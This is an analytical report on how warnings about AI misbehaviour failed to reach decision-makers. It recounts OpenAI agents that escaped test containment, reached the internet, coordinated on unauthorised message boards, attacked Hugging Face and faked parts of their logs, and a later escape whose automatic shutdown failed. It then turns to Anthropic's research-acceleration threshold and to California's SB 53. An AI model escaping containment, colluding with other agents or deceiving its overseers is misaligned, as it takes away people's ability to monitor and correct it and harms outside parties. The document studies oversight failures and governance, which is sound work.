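OpenAI's security team closed the routes it knew about on 5 and 6 July. It removed exposed credentials, told the software's maker about the flaw and rebuilt the software, which happened to wipe the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet about a day later and had built a new board by that afternoon.

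The agents that rebuilt the board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use. A security engineer finds out how an intruder got in and closes that route. An alignment researcher, who studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intended, would also ask what the model had learned from getting in, because rebuilding a server does not change what the model learned. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on.

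The people responsible for the response in July had only been told that agents took over a server, a problem that takes a day or two to repair. The same week's events could also have been described as agents learning to work together without permission, which would have been a reason to keep the model switched off until somebody understood it.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. After six days of work at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the rebuilt board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Together the agents reached milestones that they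 probably could not have reached alone. This is good independent evidence that the finding OpenAI's leaders lacked was important.

The investigators' findings are much weaker evidence about why OpenAI's leaders did not know of the early warnings. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in late May. The alert of 27 June was within that period, but nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They had also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes were. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was not part of their job.

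Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about other limits:

- OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. The investigators say that, apart from redactions they point out, nothing important to their conclusions was removed.
- They revised the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They were aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and say this affected some of their judgment calls.
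- They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and could not rule out that some had lied.

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them computing credits worth roughly $400,000. The security firm CrowdStrike also checked some of OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI says the firm was retained to assist outside lawyers, so attorney-client privilege may cover part of its work. Readers therefore mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account of its own staff for the crucial weeks in May and June.

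### Did the behaviour fall between categories?

OpenAI's explanation is that agents can behave in "novel forms that do not always fit neatly" into the usual categories of safety or security incident. Recognising such behaviour may require people from several specialties, such as alignment, security and the final stages of model training.

The agents built the first message board with credentials that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw, so a security engineer looking for a flaw might not have seen anything to fix. Communication between agents is not a fault in itself, because OpenAI trains them to collaborate on some tasks. Alignment researchers see models cheat on tests all the time. Each group could therefore see its part of the problem as familiar, much as General Motors' engineers saw a stalling car as an inconvenience.

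But neither forbidden internet access nor an intruder with administrator control is a new category. OpenAI's responders recognised the second immediately, but the tests still resumed two days later. Novelty also doesn't explain why the leaders did not know in July about a message board that on-call staff had described in June. That looks more like the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA.

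Staff may also have grown used to agents escaping, much as NASA came to treat O-ring erosion as normal. In May, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that another internal model had got around its restrictions to post test results on a public site, when it had been told to post them on Slack. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved in the attack had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. It isn't clear whether the researchers knew this in May or worked it out afterwards. In a September letter to the company, Senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while". This is one person's account, quoted at second hand, but it is consistent with the other reports.

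Deadline pressure is also a plausible explanation, and two employees have described it at OpenAI in another context, but there is no direct evidence that it affected the decisions of 27 June or 7 July. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so no launch date depended directly on it. The tests also helped OpenAI decide what safeguards its models needed, so stopping them would have set back safety work as well as the schedule.

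The main evidence that authority was unclear is OpenAI's list of remedies. The company promised to clarify who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it, which it would have had little reason to do if everyone already knew. It was also still developing a tool to halt tests quickly across the company.

No single explanation fits all the dates. OpenAI's own explanation best fits 5 to 7 July, when a security team repaired a security problem and nobody in charge realised there was also another kind of problem. Habituation seems more likely for late May, when a team saw agents reach the internet but, as far as OpenAI has reported, nobody responded. On 27 June the on-call staff understood much of what was happening but still saw no need to stop, which could reflect habituation, uncertainty about their authority, or both.

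### "Should" and "could"

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have triggered an earlier response". The two sentences are otherwise almost identical, and OpenAI does not explain the difference.

"Should" means that somebody fell short, while "could" is compatible with everyone having acted reasonably. An engineer designing a better alarm might not care which word OpenAI used, since the problem needs fixing either way. A lawyer would care, because "should" is closer to an admission that the company failed to take proper care. The blog post is also franker elsewhere, listing weaknesses in how OpenAI responded to and escalated early warnings among the things that contributed to the incident.

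The two versions then spread separately. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quoted "could". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also quoted "could" and called the verdict "careful", but its headline referred to prevention, while OpenAI had referred only to an earlier response. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quoted "should" and attributed it to the report. Readers were therefore more likely to learn that OpenAI had criticised itself if the journalist had quoted the "should" version.

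### Were the signals clear only in hindsight?

The importance of the 27 June alert is easier to see in hindsight. It came from a test in which agents were supposed to hack things, so it would have been strange for staff to stop everything at each alert. The few runs that mattered were also easy to miss among the millions of training and test runs that OpenAI later reviewed. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. Google, Meta and Anthropic have since disclosed that their own models escaped from tests and attacked other systems without the companies knowing, according to a Chinese-language summary of a *New York Times* investigation, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026).

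In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed that agents the company had meant to isolate were not isolated. That was reason enough to act, even without predicting an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could also have paused its hacking tests then, as it did for about two days in July to repair the software.

OpenAI does not say in either document how often its staff got alerts like the one on 27 June. If they got dozens every week and the rest were harmless, letting the test run was an ordinary decision that turned out badly, but it is much harder to defend if such alerts were rare.

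By 7 July, OpenAI as a company had a weaker claim than its leaders did that the danger was clear only in hindsight. Within six weeks, its staff had seen forbidden internet access, a message board and an administrator-level takeover, but apparently nobody responsible for deciding whether to restart the tests knew about all three. Restarting was reasonable for someone who knew only about the takeover and the repair, though it would have been a strange decision for someone who also knew about the other two.

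### The warning that did arrive

At least one warning about OpenAI's testing reached its top executives. *The New York Times* reported on 29 September that two employees had emailed them months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed (Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026).

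The reporters saw the messages, so this is better evidence than an employee's memory of a conversation. But the employees are anonymous, the emails have no published date, and nobody has shown that the monitoring the employees wanted would have covered the tests that went wrong. They still seem to have found a real gap, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors for agents' reasoning were not running on those tests, and that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

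These emails failed in a different way from the sightings of the message board. Executives received the warning but put the schedule first, so a better escalation route would not have helped. It is less clear whether they understood the warning. As reported, the reply covered the schedule but not whether the monitoring was good enough, so the executives may have knowingly accepted the risk or never really considered it.

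OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He added that it needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its development, 凤凰网 reports. He did not address the two emails in the reported remarks. Employees said the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many day-to-day security decisions, while Altman was not closely involved.

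Outsiders also had trouble getting through. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, said his team's report of a flaw in ChatGPT sat unprocessed in OpenAI's official reporting system until he contacted friends at the company and Stuckey. They responded promptly, which is encouraging, but most people who find a flaw don't have friends at OpenAI and have to rely on the official system.

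In November, AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cited five people familiar with the matter, reporting that staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. These earlier concerns make the two emails look less like an isolated episode, although general concerns about security are not warnings about agents in tests.

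### Four promised changes

In its technical report, OpenAI promised four changes to how it handles misbehaving models. It listed them under the heading "Changes made", but described most of them as work still to do.

| Change | What OpenAI promised in August | When it might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | A list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents | Late May, when a team saw the message board |
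| Escalation protocol | A procedure for assessing and passing on whatever monitors or employees detect | Between 27 June and 5 July, when the finding got lost |
| Named response teams | More specific rules on which teams must join a response | 5 July, when alignment researchers might have asked what the model had learned |
| Decision rights | Clear rules on who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify other companies or approve a restart | 27 June and 7 July, when tests continued or resumed |

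The triggers are probably the most useful, because someone who sees agents coordinating without permission could report it without first having to decide whether it matters, a judgement that OpenAI's staff got wrong.

OpenAI also said that its most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and that it already expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as the Challenger engineers wanted. On 27 June, the on-call staff attributed an alert to agents in a hacking test. That explained the alert but didn't show it was false, so under the new rule they should have paused the test, provided that OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

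None of this would have helped the two employees who emailed executives very much. Clear decision rights help only if the person who holds them is willing to use them. The new protocol deals with bad behaviour that someone has already detected, whereas the employees were warning about missing monitoring.

### What happened in September

Soon after the reforms, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached the internet again. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the agent kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown.

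Detection had clearly improved, since OpenAI had taken until 20 July to understand what a team first glimpsed in late May, but its ability to stop the agent had not improved nearly as much. If the flag paged anyone straight away, the run lasted five times as long as the half-hour that staff are supposed to have. The quick flag may not be typical, because OpenAI's later review also found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that OpenAI's security upgrades after the July attack had proved insufficient.

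The company's leaders reacted very differently this time. Within a week OpenAI had paused training, testing and most other use of its most capable models with tools. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI had written down in advance what had to be true for the run to be safe. Its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to the company's incident report, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). When the agent reached the internet, it contradicted that assumption, so nobody needed to debate what it meant. A team had seen much the same thing in May, but OpenAI has not described any comparable document that the team could have used to judge what it meant. Executives were also far more alert to the danger after the Hugging Face breach, so the safety case can't fully explain the different reaction.

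On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns. This is the best evidence so far that a warning from staff can now stop a release. But the decision came days after OpenAI publicly admitted a second escape, when releasing the model would have been hard to defend anyway. On 23 October OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it was resuming frontier training with stronger containment.

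## How Anthropic described faster AI research to different readers

OpenAI's leaders restarted their hacking tests in July 2026 without knowing what some of their own staff had seen. Anthropic had less trouble informing its leaders of one important finding, that AI was speeding up the company's own research. By September its chief executive was writing about this publicly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and he wanted work on preventing risks to have time to keep up.

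Documents differed considerably on how fast the research was going and whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold it had set for itself. Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that also examined OpenAI's agents, had staff working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. On 5 November it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, amended its securities filing on 10 November. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws to slow AI development and announced some steps of Anthropic's own.

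| Document | Author and main readers | Claim | Number or qualifier | What readers did not get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report, 14 August | Anthropic, for the public | AI is making Anthropic's research significantly faster | "Not yet by a factor of 2" | Anthropic's private view that the factor might already exceed 2 |
| Review of the risk report, 5 November | METR, for safety specialists and the public | Risk was low in July, but Anthropic may already have crossed its threshold | "Plausible", with one indicator at 1.97 | The full private report and other internal data behind the judgement |
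| Independent assessment, 5 November | METR, for the same readers | Anthropic's models are likely improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Amended filing, 10 November | Anthropic, for investors | Anthropic has met its threshold | Met on expectation, not on observation of current models | In the sentence on the threshold, any estimate of the speed-up |
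| Essay, 30 November | Amodei, for lawmakers and the public | "Everything is happening faster" | No figure beside that claim | In the passage on the training delay, any link to the threshold |

### Two meanings of "twice as fast"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Automation, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

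Anthropic can meet its research threshold on the basis of a forecast, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks concerns what a model can already do. Using a forecast gives Anthropic time to prepare, and it also lets the company announce that it has met the threshold without conceding that anyone has measured a doubling.

The policy's test used to be whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this doubling could refer either to AI capabilities as a whole or to the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1.

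Cotra's arithmetic suggests that doubling the rate of AI progress would probably require methods to improve at more than twice their old rate. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how well the researchers' methods use that power. If each had contributed half of past progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, the methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

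Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter about equally, so tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Her range of 2 to 3 for the rate of discovery becomes 4 to 9 for labour. Researchers also find the easy improvements first, so they need more and more help to keep up the pace. Taking this into account, she roughly guesses that AI now makes their labour about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

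"Twice as fast" and "ten times as fast" could therefore both be honest descriptions of the same company in the same month. An executive who hears 12 from the researchers and reads "not yet 2" in the risk report might reasonably conclude that one of the figures is wrong.

### How METR measured the speed-up

METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

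The estimate METR could publish is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. METR found that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, so Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two.

That figure is sensitive to METR's choices. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

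Outsiders would have struggled to make this measurement because it depends partly on models Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's report on its Haiku model, to about 1.9.

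METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so work that is harder to score may not have sped up as much.

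METR settled on "around twice" but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, without giving the range or mentioning well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz kept the range of 1.3 to 3 but called it a confidence interval. METR had offered those numbers as a judgement, and the interval it calculated for the index was 1.5 to 2.8.

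### Why METR objected to "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August report rated the risk from automated research as "low", as it had in February, although the evidence had changed. Anthropic's clearest tests no longer registered improvements, and Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company merged into production, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the rating as unchanged "but with noticeably less conviction", a difference that a reader who compared only the two ratings would have missed.

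In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate there was just below two, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had described this as roughly two instead of less than two.

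The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03. Anthropic's threshold was 2, so a tiny difference that might not be real put the company below it. The green box in the invented launch had the same fault.

Anthropic had an argument for its wording. In the private version, it judged that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR also agreed that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, so the two organisations disagreed about the threshold rather than how dangerous the models were. Anthropic could have published that reasoning, including its doubts, in two sentences. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the underlying report under Anthropic's policy, so the directors probably had a more hedged account than the public.

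In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic's previous report on the subject, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR objected to the sample size, the questions and their framing. Earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions unreliably, which is a reason to be careful with the staff's informal figure of 12 too. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, and by November METR believed that roughly this had happened.

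### What an investor could learn from the filing

Anthropic gave investors two different accounts within about a week. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in its filing in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. METR's two documents came out between the filings.

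US securities law makes companies choose such words carefully. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the company's registration statement contained a materially false statement or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove intent to deceive. If Anthropic had told investors that its research was "not yet" twice as fast, and the share price had later fallen, the investors' lawyers could have demanded the internal figures and shown the 1.97 to a jury.

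An expectation is harder to prove false than a claim about something already observed. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't untrue merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it leaves out facts that undercut the basis for its opinion. Exaggeration is also risky, because faster research is a selling point for an AI company, and a claim to have observed a doubling would need evidence.

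Saying in a filing that something "may" happen can expose a company to a lawsuit if it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over filings that presented a problem as a possibility when, they alleged, it had already happened. After METR wrote publicly that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold in July, "may imminently meet" would have been awkward to defend. That could be why Anthropic changed the wording, although companies often revise a filing several times before they sell shares.

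An investor could tell from the amended sentence that something important had happened, but not what the engineers had found. They would have to look up the policy to learn that the threshold means a doubling of overall progress, with AI as a plausible cause. The sentence includes no estimate or range, and it omits the fact that the best public evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. An investor who read that Anthropic was not relying on its observations might also have assumed there was nothing to observe, even though METR had published an estimate of 1.9 five days earlier.

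The sentence is also harder to interpret than it looks, because a company observes its own "overall rate of progress." Perhaps Anthropic meant that it could see progress accelerating but had not established that its current models were the cause. That distinction would match the two conditions in its policy. An engineer would probably have reported the speed and the cause separately.

Someone who read the filing alongside METR's assessment could learn much more about the finding, including its uncertainty, but they would have to know that the assessment existed and was relevant to the threshold in the filing. Cotra knew both, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, much bigger than the Hugging Face attack.

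### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Cotra writes that the redacted evidence includes the reasons for believing that AI is the main cause of the continuing speed-up. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have helped readers judge whether progress would keep accelerating. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers".

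That is both a commercial and a safety reason. If it is dangerous for AI research to go too fast, publishing what made it faster could spread the danger to other companies. Anthropic would probably also show much less to evaluators who were free to publish everything. It gave METR data on how it trains its models, test scores for unreleased ones and forecasts for a future one, and METR called this access unprecedented. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them if there would have been no assessment without them.

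An earlier METR review supports the idea that companies redact more when they have shared more. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback. They had based their review solely on the internal risk report, which contained far less that a competitor could use.

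The same cuts serve both Anthropic's safety interest and its commercial interest, so outsiders can't tell which one motivated any particular redaction. METR also wrote that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they will not see it. The public evidence also makes the finding look weaker than METR believes it is. A sceptic can fairly point to the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR can't respond with the withheld evidence, which it considers stronger.

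METR had at least negotiated the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly what it is, whereas readers of the paper on language models had no way of knowing that Google's lawyers had removed a result.

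Competition is a much weaker excuse for what Anthropic did not tell the public in August. The remark that Anthropic might already have exceeded a factor of 2 contains no method for a rival to copy. It might have confirmed to rivals that automating research is worthwhile, but Anthropic had already announced that its own research was significantly faster.

Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks lawmakers should see the full assessment. If Congress kept the material confidential, people outside Anthropic could judge whether the redactions were justified without helping the company's competitors.

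### What Anthropic decided

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions that follow from a risk report. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. A scientist in that role doesn't need anyone to explain what an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 means. But a chief science officer also has a stake in the research that a warning might slow. The Columbia investigators wanted people outside the programme to have the power to say no, and this arrangement doesn't provide that.

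In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei explained that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He wrote that "we" had decided this, without naming the officer or mentioning the research threshold in that passage.

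The delay may therefore have had little to do with the finding. Protecting a model's weights makes it harder to steal, and better alignment makes it less likely to misbehave, but neither slows AI research. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, which might slow it.

Another of Amodei's measures responded more clearly to AI speeding up AI research. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

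Outside forecasters expect both measures to have small effects. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop. The group's median estimate is that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and so does much of the progress. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it at every step. Lifland expects it to postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

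Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. Researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock made this estimate with the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not independent confirmation. They compare their result with Amodei's argument that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

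Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back, while Lifland was measuring how much time it gains for everyone else, so both could be right. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85.

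Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post that cites Reuters. Investors apparently did not expect the slowdown to cost the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what they understood.

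## Laws that require risk information to reach the top of a company

Anthropic's directors receive the full risk report under a company policy that Anthropic can change. Lawmakers and judges have tried to make this kind of reporting compulsory. California regulates the largest AI developers directly through SB 53, a 2025 law. The European Union has a code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply with its AI Act. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are incorporated, lets shareholders sue directors who made no effort to find out about serious problems.

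| Law | Who must be told | What | How often | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Officers and directors | Employees' anonymous reports of danger, and the company's response | Every quarter | Fine of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Risks from models used inside the company; critical safety incidents | Normally every three months; within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
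| SB 53 | The public | The safety framework; a summary of risk results for each new model | Yearly review; at release | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code | A board committee or independent body | How the company manages its most serious risks | Left to the company | Possible fine under the AI Act |
| EU code | The EU's AI Office | A report on each model; serious incidents | By release; within 2 to 15 days | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
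| Delaware law | Directors | Risks central to the business | No set schedule | Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf |

### What California's directors have to hear

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that in late January only OpenAI was publicly known to meet both thresholds.

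These large developers must give staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Every month, the company must tell the person who made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. The monthly update is a modest but useful idea, because it might have shown General Motors' lawyers how little was happening after they raised the airbag failures.

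Directors receive complaints by this route, not test results. SB 53 requires the company to send the state a regular summary of the risks from models it uses internally, but doesn't require it to give its board the same summary. A finding reaches the board only if an employee considers it alarming enough to report. The OpenAI team that saw agents on the internet in late May 2026 may not have considered that alarming enough to report.

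An employee also has to decide whether the danger is catastrophic, which under SB 53 means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. LawAI worries that employees will keep quiet because nobody can calculate this for a new kind of risk. It also points out that an engineer can use the anonymous channel in good faith, but is protected against retaliation only with "reasonable cause to believe" the report. Someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore use the channel correctly, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53.

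Contractors get no protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models. At Cruise, contractors were the first to see that the car had dragged a woman. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. If employees who do qualify show that their report contributed to their punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

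California's penalties suggest that the state cared more about stopping companies from misleading the public than about making them brief their directors. A company can be fined $1 million for misleading the public about its framework, but only $10,000 for breaching the duty to brief directors, which is in the state's Labor Code. A company with billions in revenue won't brief its board just to avoid a $10,000 fine, though it might do so to avoid a lawsuit from an employee.

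### An attack that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face breach was the first serious test of SB 53's incident rules, and OpenAI did not have to report it. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

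KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the exclusion for evaluations as one reason the breach didn't count under the law. This is debatable, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI, and the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. But an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The public learned about the breach because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

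The public would have learned little even about a reportable incident. CalMatters (2025) explained that people can't get incident reports through records requests, and companies can ask the state to protect their trade secrets before it passes a report to legislators. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers also removed assessments of models used only inside a company from the public disclosures. This secrecy is reasonable enough, since a report on how a model escaped could help someone repeat it, but it means outsiders can rarely check whether a company is complying. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually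 complying".

Only the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can seek SB 53's $1 million penalties. He was already building an AI accountability programme in February (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). In August he announced a formal investigation of the breach, and at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in mid-November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public.

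In the lawsuit, California's attorney general also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim about harm to the public. It doesn't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident, so California can pursue OpenAI over a breach that the state's own emergency office said was not reportable.

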